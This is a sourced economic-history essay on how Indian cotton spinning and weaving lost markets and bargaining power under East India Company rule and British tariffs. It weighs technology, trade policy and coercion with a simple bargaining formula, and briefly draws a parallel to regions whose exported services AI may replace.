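# What the collapse of Indian handloom weaving suggests about AI-driven loss of regional bargaining power

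## What India wove, what it lost, and what bargaining power means

Before the nineteenth century, India made and exported more cotton cloth than any other country. *How India Clothed the World* (Riello and Roy, 2009) puts South Asia's share of the world's textile output in the late eighteenth century at about a quarter. Under British rule, which began in Bengal in the mid-eighteenth century and ended in 1947, India lost its cloth export trade and almost all of its hand spinning, and became a large market for the cotton mills of Lancashire in northern England. Some regions now live by selling one kind of work to distant customers, such as software from India or call-centre services from the Philippines, and AI systems can do a growing part of that work.

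Historians dispute whether "collapse" accurately describes what happened to Indian textiles. The word fits the export trade and hand spinning, but it fits hand weaving poorly. Roy (2011), in *Consumption of cotton cloth in India, 1795-1940*, estimates that handloom output fell by about a third between 1860 and 1880. By 1940 it was nearly twice its 1820 level, although factory power looms had by then taken most of the market.

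The best-known line about the weavers has no traceable source. In *Capital*, Karl Marx quoted the Governor-General of India as saying in 1834–35 that "the bones of the cotton-weavers are bleaching the plains of India". The historian Morris D. Morris found no such words in the Governor-General's report or private papers, according to *Mughal Decline, Climate Change, and Britain's Industrial Ascent* (Clingingsmith and Williamson 2005).

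### From cotton to cloth

Cultivators and landless labourers grew the cotton as seasonal work. Women removed the seeds and spun the fibre into yarn on a wheel, mostly part-time and at home. In the weaver's household, women prepared the warp, the lengthwise threads on the loom, and a man wove full-time. Washers and dyers finished the cloth, and merchants or brokers sold it.

Ian Wendt, in a chapter of Riello and Roy, used Dutch and English company archives to work out how the labour and the value were divided among these people. His figures cover coarse and medium-quality plain cloth in south India between 1650 and 1800.

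| Stage | Who did it | Share of workers | Share of the cloth's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cotton | Cultivators and landless labourers, seasonally | 27–33% | 20–23% |
| Spinning | Mostly women, part-time | 50–60% | 38–43% |
| Weaving, with preparation of the warp | Weaver households | 8–10% | 18–26% |
| Washing and dyeing | Washer households | 1–1.5% | 3–4% |
| Selling the cloth | Merchants, brokers, some weavers | about 1% | 5% or more |

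The rest of the value came from cleaning, carrying and trading cotton and yarn. Weaver households, the focus of most histories, were thus about a tenth of the workforce, and spinners were more than half. Women's textile work brought many households about 20 rupees a year, a third to a half of their income.

Company accounts from 1790, which Prasannan Parthasarathi uses in the same volume, are consistent with this. At Vizagapatnam on the south-east coast, spinning made up 24 to 39% of the cost of ordinary longcloth, a plain export fabric, and weaving 19 to 28%. Weaving made up a larger share of the price of finer cloth, rising at nearby Ingeram from 18% for the coarsest longcloth to 52% for the finest. A machine that replaced spinners would therefore affect far more households than one that replaced weavers. It would even help weavers for a time by making yarn cheaper.

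### Buyers at home and abroad

Village producers met the great majority of India's demand for cloth with little or no trade, according to Prakash's *From market-determined to coercion-based*, though luxury cloth moved between regions. Cloth for export came from a few regions: Gujarat in the west, the Coromandel coast in the south-east, and Bengal.

Merchants from those districts had long sold cloth around the Indian Ocean. Javanese and Malay spice sellers accepted only textiles in exchange, and in the 1660s caravans carried 25,000 to 30,000 camel loads of Indian cotton goods to Persia each year. European trading companies entered the trade in the early seventeenth century. Parthasarathi (2005), in *Cotton Textile Exports from the Indian Subcontinent, 1680-1780*, judges that the two largest foreign markets of the eighteenth century were probably West Africa and the region from North Africa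 to West Asia. In West Africa, European traders exchanged the cloth for enslaved people, and between 1720 and 1750 about half of the textiles Britain shipped there were Indian.

Exports were a small share of the cloth India wove. A common figure for exports at their late eighteenth-century peak is 50 million yards a year. Roy puts total output in 1820 at 1,065 million square yards. If a yard of cloth is roughly a square yard, peak exports were a little under 5% of the 1820 output. Roy's estimate of the export share in 1795 is lower, at 1 to 2%.

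Both numbers in that fraction are uncertain. Nobody counted India's cloth in 1820, so Roy estimated it from raw cotton. He multiplied the acreage, itself projected back from later surveys, by 90 pounds of clean cotton an acre, subtracted raw cotton exports, allowed a tenth for quilts and other uses and a quarter for loss in spinning, and added a little imported yarn. He then converted the yarn to cloth at 6.5 square yards to the pound. That ratio comes from a Major Briggs, who showed a parliamentary committee a bundle of Indian clothes that measured 32.5 square yards and weighed five pounds. A textbook table, Macmillan's *Cotton Textile Production and Consumption in India*, gives 1,741 million yards for 1801, which would lower the export share to about 3%.

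The export figure is weaker. Parthasarathi traced it to a 1957 book on the British cotton industry by R. Robson, who had combined shipments to Britain in the 1790s with those to the rest of Europe, America, Arabia and the Persian Gulf. Robson counted only what Europeans shipped. Asian merchants also exported a great deal, but there are no records from which to count their exports.

Parthasarathi also objects to dividing by the output of all India, since so few districts wove for export. Om Prakash estimated that Dutch and English purchases alone supported about 10% of textile employment in Bengal around 1700. Parthasarathi's own estimate for south-eastern India in the 1720s is 22% of output, or 11% if the region used twice as much cotton as he thinks. In the Godavari delta, a small area on the Coromandel coast, the Dutch and English companies bought around half of all cloth in the late seventeenth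 century. These numbers are also rough, but by these estimates losing foreign buyers hit a district like the Godavari delta very hard, though it had little effect on India's total cloth output. The local shares are the relevant ones for judging the bargaining power of a region, meaning a country or a part of one that depends on a common set of exports.

### From about 1700 to 1947

In the two decades after 1700, Parliament shut most Indian cottons out of the English market, though merchants kept shipping them through London to Africa and elsewhere. The Mughal empire, which ruled most of the subcontinent in 1700, broke up after 1707. From the middle of the century the English East India Company, a chartered trading firm with its own army, conquered much of the territory where it bought its cloth.

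Sales to Britain nevertheless kept growing for a time. Macmillan's table shows them rising from 632,000 pieces a year in 1750–54 to 1.36 million in 1800–04, then falling to 542,000 in the early 1820s and 193,000 in the early 1830s. The Company lost its monopoly of trade between Britain and India in 1813. In 1830 it stopped buying cloth in south India, which left many weavers there without their main customer.

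By 1840 India imported more cotton cloth than it exported, and by 1860 net imports were 825 million square yards, nearly as much as its own handlooms made. Hand spinning lasted longer than historians once thought. Roy dates its steep decline to the years after 1860, when railways carried machine-made yarn inland and mills in India began to spin on a large scale. By 1920 India's mills were weaving slightly more cloth than the country imported. Tariffs rose in the 1920s and 1930s, and by 1940 imports had dropped to less than two-fifths of their 1920 level. At independence in 1947, India had a large factory textile industry, a large handloom industry and very little hand spinning.

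### Two meanings of deindustrialisation

Absolute deindustrialisation is a fall in the number of people working in industry. Relative deindustrialisation is a fall in industry's share of all employment. Clingingsmith and Williamson call these "strong" and "weak" deindustrialisation. If a country goes from 10 million industrial workers out of 50 million workers to 11 million out of 70 million, industry's share drops from 20% to under 16%, even if no weaver has left the trade.

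Much of the disagreement over India comes from confusing these or using yet another measure. Clingingsmith and Williamson report that India produced about 25% of the world's industrial output in 1750 and only 2% in 1900. Factory growth in Europe and America could account for much of that fall even if India's own output had not declined. Nagar (2024), in *Essays in the Economic History of India*, considers comparison with the rest of the world a poor definition, partly because India built a major modern industry in the same period. Broadberry, Custodis and Gupta, measuring output rather than jobs in *India and the great divergence*, find a small absolute decline in the first three decades of the nineteenth century.

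The starting date also matters. Konrad Specker found that the number of looms in the Madras region tended to rise between 1820 and 1870, and concluded that nobody had "destroyed" the industry. Parthasarathi, in Riello and Roy, replies that a count beginning in the 1820s misses the looms that went out of use when foreign buyers left. He adds that a loom idle for half the year counts the same as a busy one, that weavers had moved to coarser and cheaper cloth, and that loom counts leave out spinners. The last point is the hardest to answer because so many of the workers were spinners.

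### Three accounts of the cause

Proponents of the technology account, recently including Roy and Nagar, argue that machines in Britain and later in India made yarn and plain cloth so cheaply that hand producers could not match the price. The nationalist writers Dadabhai Naoroji, R. C. Dutt and Jawaharlal Nehru popularized the trade-policy account, in which Britain shielded its own market while denying India tariffs behind which its industry could have adapted. Parthasarathi, for south India, and Prakash, for Bengal, argue for the political-power account, in which the East India Company used its position as ruler to drive out rival buyers and dictate terms to weavers.

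Few historians hold to only one of these accounts, and how much weight each deserves has to be measured. But the accounts describe different mechanisms, and a little algebra shows how they differ.

### Bargaining power in one formula

Bargaining power is the ability of a worker, firm or region to obtain a larger share of the gains from a deal. It depends heavily on the outside option, which is what a party gets if the deal fails, such as another buyer, another supplier or another job. The price of a deal can be written as

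p = c + b(v − c)

Here v is the most the buyer would pay, and c is the least the seller would accept given their other options. The gain is v − c, and b is the seller's share of it, between 0 and 1.

If a weaver sells a piece of cloth with v = 100, c = 40 and b = 1/2, the gain is 60. The weaver gets 40 plus half the gain, so the price is 70. The examples that follow change one of these values at a time.

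| Change | Most the seller could receive | Least the seller would accept | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 40 | 70 |
| A rival machine offers similar cloth at 60 | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| A 25% duty on the buyer's payment | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| A ban on other buyers | 100 | 20 | 60 |

The machine lowers v, because a buyer who can get similar cloth for 60 will not pay more. With the duty, the cloth is still worth 100 to the buyer, but the treasury takes 20 of every 100 spent, so at most 80 can reach the weaver. The ban lowers c, because a weaver who refuses the one remaining buyer now has only, say, field labour to fall back on. It does not change the cloth or its final market. A market with one buyer, or so few that they can set the price, is a monopsony.

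The last two rows give the same price, so a historian cannot tell from a weaver's pay alone which cause was at work. The buyer spends 75 in total under the duty, and the treasury collects 15 of it. The buyer spends 60 under the ban and keeps a gain of 40, up from 30. The historian also has to find out who else was bidding for the cloth and what it sold for in its final market.

They also differ in how they could be reversed. Lifting the ban or the duty returns the price to 70. After the machine arrives, even a weaver who captured the entire gain (b = 1) would get only 60. India could recover part of the loss with a duty on machine cloth. If the cloth sold at 60, a 25% duty would raise its price to Indian buyers to 75 and the weaver's price from 50 to 57.5, at the expense of Indian consumers.

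Political power can also affect b. The south Indian weavers Parthasarathi describes bargained from a strong position before 1760, but the Company then cut out the merchant brokers, limited the weavers' freedom to move and defeated their protests. Tying weavers to one place lowers c, and defeating their protests lowers b. If v is again 100 and c is again 40, a fall in b from 1/2 to 1/4 lowers the price from 70 to 55.

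A seller whose c rises gets a better price only while the buyer stays. If c climbs to 65 while a rival's cloth holds v at 60, there is no sale. Clingingsmith and Williamson argue that the break-up of the Mughal empire and more frequent drought made grain expensive in the eighteenth century, which pushed up the money wages that textile workers needed. Spinners faced a similar loss of sales when v fell. In 1828 a Bengali widow, who had raised and married off three daughters on her earnings from yarn, wrote that weavers used to come to her door and advance her cash. They had stopped coming, and at the market they would not buy even at a quarter of the old price. They were using English yarn, and she wrote, "When I examined the yarn I indeed found it better than mine."

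The same terms apply to larger parties. For a merchant firm selling Indian muslin in London, v depended on the price of British muslin and c on what buyers in Cairo or Java would pay. A call-centre company in Manila is in the same position with a client that could hand its calls to an AI system. Governments also bargain this way over market access, where the outside option is largely the power to tax or shut out the other side's goods. That requires tariff autonomy, a country's power to set its own import duties, but for most of the nineteenth century London set the government of India's tariff policy.

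## Weavers under the East India Company

The political-power account rests on events in Bengal and south India between the 1750s and the 1810s, when the East India Company both bought cloth and governed the people who wove it. Adam Smith condemned that combination in 1776, writing that such companies were "destructive to those who have the misfortune to fall under their government" (quoted in Miller 2024, *The virtuous spiral of Smithian growth*). How much harm the Company did to weavers depends on how they had sold their cloth before it ruled them.

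### Cash before cloth

Weavers made some standard cloths at their own risk and took them to market, but merchants ordered most of the cloth they traded over long distances and advanced cash for it. Prakash describes how this worked in Bengal before 1757. A European company employed a broker who knew local prices and which merchants kept their promises. The broker brought in merchants, who agreed to deliver a set number of pieces of each kind by a set date at a set price, and received 50 to 65% of the value in advance. These merchants made similar agreements with weavers, directly or through a head weaver, and passed on cash for yarn and food.

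At delivery the company's staff compared the pieces with a sample and marked down or refused those that fell short. Often the cloth they accepted was worth less than the advance, and the merchant owed the company the difference. The companies lost money on these debts but seldom stopped dealing with an indebted merchant, because he would have taken his cloth to a rival. Merchants who had advanced money to weavers had first claim on their cloth, and some used the debt to force weavers to work for them.

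The advance also had advantages for the weaver. It carried no interest, while lenders charged 7 to 8% in the countryside and 12 to 15% in towns, as Bishnupriya Gupta notes in a chapter of Riello and Roy. Indian weavers bought their own yarn and owned the cloth until delivery, whereas under the European putting-out system the merchant supplied the raw material. If yarn became expensive, a weaver could use less of it, and if the company then refused the piece, sell it to someone else. A weaver could also take a second order and fill it first, or return the advance and cancel the original order. As late as 1776, weavers in two Bengal districts returned the Company's money and refused to work for the Company.

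All this depended on having other buyers, and in 1700 there were many. Dutch officials at Hugli, a river port in Bengal, reported that year that nobody could force the weavers any more and that they wove whatever paid them best. In 1709 a group of suppliers refused new Dutch contracts until the Dutch company promised to stop docking their pay for small departures from the sample. They also wanted refunds for the previous season.

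### South Indian weavers and their earnings

Parthasarathi makes the same case for the south-east coast in *The Transition to a Colonial Economy* (2001). He argues that when yarn and food prices rose, weavers there made the merchants bear the increase, so the weavers' share of the price held steady. Kanakalatha Mukund's figures for the late seventeenth century show that when a buyer would not pay more, weavers made thinner cloth and merchants signed contracts for less of it. The English Company raised its price by 8% in 1692 and by another 10% in 1694, but in 1695 it could still contract for only 15% of the cloth it wanted.

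Parthasarathi argues that weavers lost this strong position after 1760 because of the Company's powers as a ruler. But in his own data, longcloth prices at Cuddalore, a port south of Madras, rose until the early 1730s and then stayed level into the 1780s, with no break around 1760. If weavers became worse off, it must have been because they spent more on yarn and food or because their cloth was graded more strictly.

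Parthasarathi has also argued that south Indian wages, measured in grain, matched those of north-western Europe in the late eighteenth century. Nagar disputes this, using the journal of Francis Buchanan, a Scottish doctor whom the Company sent through the south in 1800. At Bangalore, in the state of Mysore, weavers who had made silk goods for the royal court earned good money, but a weaver of coarse cloth could make no more than 3 pence a day, or 750 pence over 250 working days. Without other earnings, that would cover a year's food and cloth for a family that ate ragi, a cheap millet (561 pence), but not for one that ate coarse rice (921 pence). Neither budget included fuel, soap or housing.

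The Company had defeated Mysore's ruler only the year before, so its way of buying cloth cannot explain those earnings, though years of war might. In Coimbatore, which the Company had also recently conquered, most weavers were in debt to local merchants. This evidence doesn't show what weavers on the coast earned in the 1740s. Weavers could also bargain well and stay poor, because in the formula of the previous section a large share *b* of a small gain is still a small sum, and poor pay for other work kept *c* low.

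### Bengal in 1767

In Bengal the change came with the battle of Plassey in 1757, which made the Company the strongest power in the province. Within months its agents were seizing cloth that weavers had made for the Dutch. In 1765 the Company also won the right to collect the province's taxes. After years of complaints, the Dutch obtained a joint inquiry with the English and French in 1767. The Dutch representative, Johannes Mathias Ross, wrote a long report, and Prakash based his chapter in Riello and Roy on it.

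At Haripal, a weaving district in western Bengal, Ross learned that the Company had made the best weavers accept advances for all the cloth they could weave in a year, which left them no time to work for other buyers. On 6 May the Company's representative, John Bitter, ordered the arrest of six weavers who had been protesting about low prices and the conduct of the Company's agents. Three days later the English ordered all weavers to work only for them for three months. Weavers who still owed cloth to the Dutch offered to return the money.

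Bitter then moved to Khirpai as the Company's commercial Resident, the official in charge of buying. He detained the 41 merchants who supplied him and told each one how many pieces to deliver. Those who refused to sign received ten strokes of the cane and went to jail, and after a few days they signed. According to Ross, Bitter's chief agent had whipped one merchant to death. The merchants treated weavers in much the same way. One merchant tied rejected cloth around the necks of three weavers and sent them home under guard, at their own expense, with orders to buy replacements.

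Ross calculated that the Dutch would pay about 12½ rupees, and private English traders 14, for a piece that the Company bought for 10. Weavers reportedly lost one or two rupees on the yarn in every piece they made for the Company. Inspection lowered their pay further. The Company sorted each piece five times on its way to Calcutta, and the Dutch would gladly have accepted its third quality as their first. In 1767, Bitter rejected 896 pieces and returned them to the merchants for a private payment of 3 rupees each, plus half a rupee for the chief agent. The merchants sold many of them for 6½ to 7 rupees more than the Company's valuation.

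A delegation of weavers took a petition to Calcutta and came back with an order for better prices. Bitter ignored the order and threatened to arrest them if they persisted. In eight days that July, 26 weavers abandoned their looms, and Ross expected another 23 to follow.

Ross worked for a rival, and his employers wanted the English to assign them a fixed body of weavers, which would not have been a free market. Some of his numbers are also weak. He estimated that 7,310 weavers were missing from Haripal and neighbouring Dhaniakhali by assuming that each of the 3,223 looms there needed four people. Nagar uses a figure of two workers per loom for the early nineteenth century, and at that ratio fewer than 900 would have been missing. The gap between the English and Dutch prices also overstates how much the English underpaid. Ross complained that weavers charged other buyers more to make up for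 their losses on Company cloth, so the price in an open market would probably have been somewhat below 12½ rupees.

In April 1776 the Company's own chief at Luckipore, in eastern Bengal, told his superiors that they were paying weavers less than the cloth cost to make. He wrote that the weavers covered the loss by selling secretly to private traders.

### Rules for weavers

In a public notice of April 1775 from Fort William, its headquarters in Calcutta, the Company gave weavers "perfect and entire liberty to deal with any persons whom they pleased" and threatened to severely punish anyone who forced advances on them. But since 1770 it had been introducing penalties for late delivery, unfinished orders and secret sales.

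Regulation XXXI of 1793, which the nationalist historian R. C. Dutt later reprinted in part, shows how the two policies fitted together. Weavers could refuse the Company's advance, but those who accepted it could not give the promised cloth or labour to anyone else, and could be sued if they sold elsewhere. If deliveries were late, the Resident could post guards over the weaver to speed up the work. Weavers who had more than one loom and employed others owed a penalty of 35% of the price of each undelivered piece.

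Debt made these rules harsher than ordinary contract enforcement. A weaver whose cloth failed inspection had to replace it, which meant buying more yarn and often borrowing more, and a weaver in debt to the Company could not leave. The old right to return an advance was little use to someone who had already spent it on yarn for rejected cloth.

Surat, the main port of western India, offers a rough comparison, because the Company shared power there until 1800. That year, merchants working for the Company complained that the men of a broker named Vamal were going from house to house, offering weavers more and carrying off the cloth. Lakshmi Subramanian argues in Riello and Roy that weavers and merchants around Surat kept much of their independence as long as the Company's authority was incomplete. After the Company annexed the city, its officials began copying the Bengal system. Some weavers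 gave up weaving to join the Company's army.

There is much better evidence that the Company used canings, jail, guards and forced advances than that its men cut off the thumbs of Bengal's muslin weavers, a famous story with very little support. The nearest contemporary account is in William Bolts's *Considerations on India Affairs* (1772), which says that some winders of raw silk had cut off their own thumbs so that nobody could force them to wind. Bolts was a merchant with a grudge against the Company, which had expelled him from Bengal.

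### Was the Company really the only buyer?

Gupta doubts that the Company's political power decided what weavers earned. She argues that Bengal had many buyers and that the Company controlled perhaps a third of output. It regularly failed to get the cloth it had ordered, even though it had courts and guards. Ross's figures from Khirpai are consistent with her view. The Company required only about one and a half pieces a month from each loom it reserved there in 1767, though a loom could make five. Prakash suspects, without firm evidence, that the merchants sold the rest elsewhere.

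Hameeda Hossain's *The Company Weavers of Bengal* (1988), on which Gupta draws, describes how weavers divided their time early in the season between the Company's order and cheaper cloth for private traders. The money from the private sales let them finish the Company's pieces. Hossain also collected prices for plain muslin.

| Muslin, rupees per piece | Average price, 1764–66 | Company's offer, 1790 | Price weavers would accept, 1790 |
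|---|---|---|---|
| Middling | 9.2 | 9.8 | 13.5 |
| Fine | 12.5 | 16.0 | 18.0 |
| Superfine | 17.5 | 28.3 | 35.0 |

Weavers needed higher prices because their costs had risen. At Dhaka, the centre of fine muslin weaving in eastern Bengal, the price of a maund of raw cotton (about 82 pounds) rose from 2 rupees in 1738 to 24 in 1762. In Gupta's view, the Company could not pay much more because it had to sell at the European price, which British machines were pushing down. In her model, the Company gets less cloth than it orders when Indian costs rise, whether it competes with other buyers or is the only buyer.

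That last result weakens her case, because it means we cannot tell from the shortfalls which kind of market Bengal had. The prices of 1767 are better evidence. The Dutch sold in much the same European market as the English and still paid about a quarter more, a dozen years before British spinners had a machine that could make good muslin yarn. Force can explain that difference, but a ceiling on European prices cannot. By 1790 British muslin was a serious competitor, so Gupta's explanation is more convincing for those years. The Company was never the sole buyer in Bengal, but it could act like one towards weavers it had bound with advances. Other weavers sold to private traders, or to both them and the Company.

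### Output after Plassey

Susil Chaudhury, a historian of eighteenth-century Bengal, writes that the Company and its servants "ruined" the province's handloom industry after Plassey. Part of his evidence concerns Asian merchants, whose trade is largely missing from European records. By one estimate he cites, they bought two-thirds of the cloth that Dhaka exported in 1747. If the Company drove these buyers away, European records would show its own growing shipments but little of the lost trade.

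Nagar replies with estimates of all the cotton yarn that Bengal's weavers used, regardless of who bought the cloth. The figures in this table come from applying Nagar's conversion ratios to each starting point, and they exclude neighbouring Bihar.

| Year | Starting point | Yarn used, million pounds |
|---|---|---|
| About 1750 | Robert Allen's estimate of cloth output | 25 |
| 1765 | Tirthankar Roy's estimate of cloth output | 29 |
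| 1789 | Cotton imports, in a year of very poor harvest | 17 |
| 1791 | Indrajit Ray's estimate of raw cotton | 24 |
| About 1800 | Average cotton imports from customs records | 29 |

Nagar concludes that yarn use rose after Plassey and stayed just under 30 million pounds in normal years for decades. The evidence for a rise is weaker than the evidence against a collapse. The first two figures are converted from cloth at 6.5 square yards to the pound, the ratio from Major Briggs's bundle of clothes, while the last three come from raw cotton. Allen himself had assumed much heavier cloth, at 2.5 square yards to the pound, which would put the 1750 figure at about 64 million pounds and mean that Bengal's industry had shrunk by more than half by 1800. Nagar considers Allen's weight right only for extremely coarse cloth. Even so, the increase between 1750 and 1800 disappears at about 5.5 square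 yards to the pound.

The later figures, which do not depend on Briggs, show that the industry was still very large thirty to forty years after Plassey, despite the famine of 1770. A quarter of the weavers at Santipur, north of Calcutta, died of hunger in that famine, according to Shahin (2026). Miller cites estimates by Gupta that India's industrial output per head also rose after 1750, though the gain did not last. Prakash similarly concludes from the Dutch records that weavers and merchants lost a substantial part of their share to the Company and to private English traders, while output was somewhat disrupted and then recovered. That recovery is consistent with the use of forced advances, which required weavers to keep weaving.

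### Dhaka

The weight of yarn used is a poor measure of fine muslin production, because muslin weighs very little. Parthasarathi's complaint that loom counts don't show a shift to coarser and cheaper cloth applies to yarn totals too. In 1776 about 8,400 looms in and around Dhaka were weaving for export. Nagar assumes that an ordinary loom used about 124 pounds of yarn a year. At that rate Dhaka's export looms would have used about a million pounds, less than 4% of Bengal's total, and muslin looms must have used far less. The whole trade could have disappeared without visibly changing Nagar's series.

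Demand for Dhaka's fine cloth vanished over about forty years. The East India Company accounted for less of that demand than its reputation suggests. In one set of sales from Dhaka's weaving centres in 1786, the Company bought only 13%, and most of the rest went to individual merchants, including Company employees trading for themselves. But fine muslin depended heavily on European customers, and weavers who lost them could not easily sell it at a village market. From the 1780s the price of muslin in London fell as British output grew, and British duties on Indian cloth made matters worse. The Company stopped buying at Dhaka in 1817.

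Dhaka's export trade survived sixty years of the Company's power in Bengal and ended when the cloth lost its market in Europe. This makes it harder to argue, on the political-power account, that coercion ended the trade. Coercion did reduce what weavers earned in those sixty years, and it probably left them with fewer savings and fewer other buyers when the Company withdrew. English yarn did not end the trade, since machine-spun yarn first reached Dhaka in 1824, seven years after the Company had stopped buying.

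Many skilled weavers left. Shahin describes weavers migrating to Nadia, the district around Santipur, because of banditry and politics as well as falling demand. They took seed of Dhaka's own cotton, but the thread they got from it was never as good. Karl Marx claimed in an 1853 newspaper article that Dhaka's population had dropped from 150,000 to 20,000, but he cited no census. Gadre (2021) reprints the passage in *Deindustrialisation and the Drain Theory*.

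James Taylor, a British official who lived in Dhaka, described a smaller industry producing cheaper cloth in the 1840s. Weavers still wove muslin, including a plain sort that took eight days to make and sold for two rupees a piece. Some had switched to English yarn. Spinners in eastern Bengal still used about 12 million pounds of short, coarse hill cotton a year, much of it weighed before the seeds were removed. English mills had not yet undersold them in that kind of yarn.

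## British duties on Indian cloth and India's open market

According to the trade-policy account, Britain shut Indian cloth out of the British market while keeping India open to British cloth. Both claims are true for part of the period. How much harm this did depends on when the duties rose, how high they went, and how much Indian cloth British people had been buying.

### The Calico Acts

English wool and silk makers began campaigning against Indian cottons in the 1670s. In 1700 Parliament banned the use in England of cottons printed, painted or dyed in India, and put a 15% duty on muslins and white calicoes, both plain cotton cloths. Merchants could still import white cloth, and a trade in printing it soon grew up in London. Parliament responded in 1721 by banning the use of nearly all printed, painted, checked and striped cottons, including British ones.

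These laws, known as the Calico Acts, left large gaps. Muslins were exempt, and British printers could still use cloth that mixed cotton with linen. Merchants could also land Indian cloth in London and ship it on to foreign and colonial buyers. According to Tomlinson's *Bengal textiles, British Industrialisation, and the Company Raj* (2000), the 1721 ban had no clear effect on India's total cloth exports, which kept growing through the 1720s and 1730s. In 1788 the East India Company's directors estimated that Britain re-exported 85% of the Indian calicoes and 40% of the Indian muslins it imported.

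In 1774 Parliament let British makers sell printed cottons at home. Richard Arkwright had campaigned for the change because his new spinning frame made cotton thread strong enough for the warp. Parliament kept its ban on the sale of Indian printed cloth in Britain. In 1813 a merchant named John Ranking told a House of Commons committee that traders could still import it only for re-export.

### The duties on plain cloth

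Plain Indian cloth could enter Britain if the importer paid duty. Most of the rates below come from *Onset of the industry's decline*, a thesis chapter on three weaving districts of Bengal, which takes them from parliamentary papers and older histories. The rate in the first 1813 row is the sum of the duties that Ranking listed for the committee.

| Year | White calicoes | Muslins |
|---|---|---|
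| 1700 | 15% | 15% |
| 1765 | 45% | 45% |
| 1783 | 18% | 18% |
| 1802 | 27–30% | 27–30% |
| 1813, before a new surcharge | 72% | 37% |
| 1813, with the surcharge | 85% | 44% |
| 1814 | 67% | 37% |
| 1826 | 10% | 10% |

Parliament cut the duty on Indian cloth in 1783 because the old rate encouraged smuggling, then raised it during the wars with France. By 1803 the highest rate was 59%, according to *The Calico Acts* (Pseudoerasmus, 2017). Tomlinson thinks the government mainly wanted revenue, but Ranking called the charge "a protecting duty to encourage our own manufactures". British cotton cloth was also taxed, at 3½ pence a square yard from 1787.

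In the bargaining formula, a duty of 85% leaves the seller at most 54 from a buyer willing to spend 100. With *c* at 40 and an equal split of the gain, the weaver's price drops from 70 to 47. But the 85% duty applied only to cloth used in Britain. By Ranking's figures, the duty on cloth for re-export was just over 3% for calicoes and 10% for muslins.

### India's own duties

Importers paid a 2½% duty on British cotton cloth entering India. The charges on Indian cloth moved within India were often higher, because the Company collected transit duties at inland toll-houses, as earlier rulers had done. In 1835 the British politician Lord Ellenborough listed these charges: 5% on raw cotton, 7½% on yarn, 2½% on cloth, and another 2½% if the cloth was dyed after it had received its pass. He put the total at 17½%.

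That total is too high, because cotton and yarn are worth less than the finished cloth. If cotton made up about a fifth of the cloth's value and yarn about three-fifths, as in Wendt's figures for south India, the charges come to roughly 11% of the value of dyed cloth. This is still more than four times the rate charged on British cloth at the port. Traders also faced delays and bribes. Holt Mackenzie, a senior Company official, wrote in 1825 that some goods passed through ten customs houses on their way to the coast, and that the bribes could wipe out a small trader's profit.

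Cloth that villagers spun, wove and sold locally would have escaped most of the transit duties. The Company abolished these duties in Bengal in 1836 and in Madras in 1844, yet India's net imports of cloth grew enormously between 1840 and 1860. The duties therefore can't explain most of the growth in imports, though they must have hurt weavers who sold to distant towns.

India's import duties stayed low for longer. In April 1859, a draft Indian tariff proposed raising the general rate from 5% to 10%, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Lancashire's manufacturers later fought such increases.

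### The opening of trade in 1813

Until 1813 private British merchants needed the East India Company's permission to trade with India. Cotton manufacturers joined the campaign against the monopoly because Napoleon had closed European ports to them and they wanted new customers. Miller quotes the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who say that the end of the monopoly brought a "massive inflow of textiles" into India and began the country's deindustrialisation.

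The reversal was fast. Calcutta exported about £2 million of cotton goods to London in 1813, but in 1830 it imported about £2 million of British cottons. In the sixteen years after the market opened, private merchants traded nearly three times as much as the Company.

The new law also made it easier to export from India. In one customs series, cloth shipments from Calcutta to Britain rose from 919 bales in 1814 to 3,842 in 1815, then fell to 536 in 1819. The series must omit a lot of cloth, because it records only 557 bales for 1813, far too few to be worth £2 million. If Indian cloth had still been competitive, private merchants would have had good reason to keep buying it. The opening mattered so much because it came just as peace returned and British costs were falling.

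### Dutt's argument

R. C. Dutt, who had served in India's colonial administration, made the best-known case against these policies at the start of the twentieth century. He relied heavily on H. H. Wilson, a British historian of India, who wrote that in 1813 Indian cottons and silks could sell profitably in Britain at 50 to 60% below the price of English ones. Wilson argued that without duties of 70 or 80%, the mills of Paisley and Manchester would have stopped almost as soon as they started, and that an independent India would have retaliated with duties of its own.

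Dutt's argument holds only if India would have kept its British customers without the duties, the loss of those customers was large, and a self-governing India would have taxed British cloth.

### Would British customers have stayed?

Even without the duties, Indian muslin would probably not have held the British market for long. In 1793, when the duty was about 20%, the East India Company's directors reported that every shop sold British muslins at a quarter to a third less than Indian ones. They estimated that Britain consumed under 10% of the Indian muslins and calicoes it imported. Removing a 20% duty would have cut the Indian price by a sixth at most, so British muslin would still have been about 10 to 20% cheaper. The directors had a reason to exaggerate, because they were trying to talk the government out of a new ban on Indian cloth.

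Wilson's claim is more believable for plain calicoes, which were taxed at about twice the rate of muslins. That duty rose steeply after 1802, and Indian weavers may well have lost some years of calico sales as a result. But according to Tomlinson, by 1820 cloth cost 30 to 150% more to make in Bengal than in England, before shipping or duty. Henry St George Tucker, a Company director whom Dutt himself quoted, wrote in 1823 that Indian cottons had lost their place in Britain partly because of a 67% duty "but chiefly from the effect of superior machinery".

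Britain cut the duty to 10% in 1826, but by Macmillan's figures, sales of Indian cloth to Britain still fell by almost two-thirds between the early 1820s and the early 1830s. This suggests that the duty was not the main obstacle. However, the old trading networks may have collapsed by then, so an earlier cut might have worked.

Ray (2009), in *Identifying the woes of the cotton textile industry in Bengal*, dates the start of the industry's decline to the mid-1820s, about when the duties came down. Ray accepts that the duties hurt exports but thinks British technology better explains the decline. Export volumes from before then may overstate demand, however. Tomlinson points out that the Company used cloth to move Indian tax revenue to London, where it had debts to pay, so it had a reason to keep shipping cloth that sold badly.

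### Markets where Britain's import duties did not apply

India also lost customers in markets outside Britain and India. Clingingsmith and Williamson cite these shares from the historian Joseph Inikori.

| Indian textiles as a share of | Early 18th century | 1780s | 1840s |
|---|---|---|---|
| The West African trade | about 38% (1730s) | 22% | 3% |
| English trade with southern Europe | over 20% (1720s) | about 6% | under 4% |

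Parliament left British and Indian cloth to compete in the Atlantic trade, so duties at British ports can't directly explain these losses. Machines can't explain all of them either, because most of the fall in southern Europe had happened by the 1780s, when British mills had only just begun to make cheap all-cotton cloth. Clingingsmith and Williamson blame rising costs in India for the early losses. War probably contributed too. Tomlinson notes that in the 1750s and 1760s British makers of checked cloth could win African buyers only when something disrupted the Indian supply. India's share could also have fallen without its sales falling, if the trade as a whole was growing.

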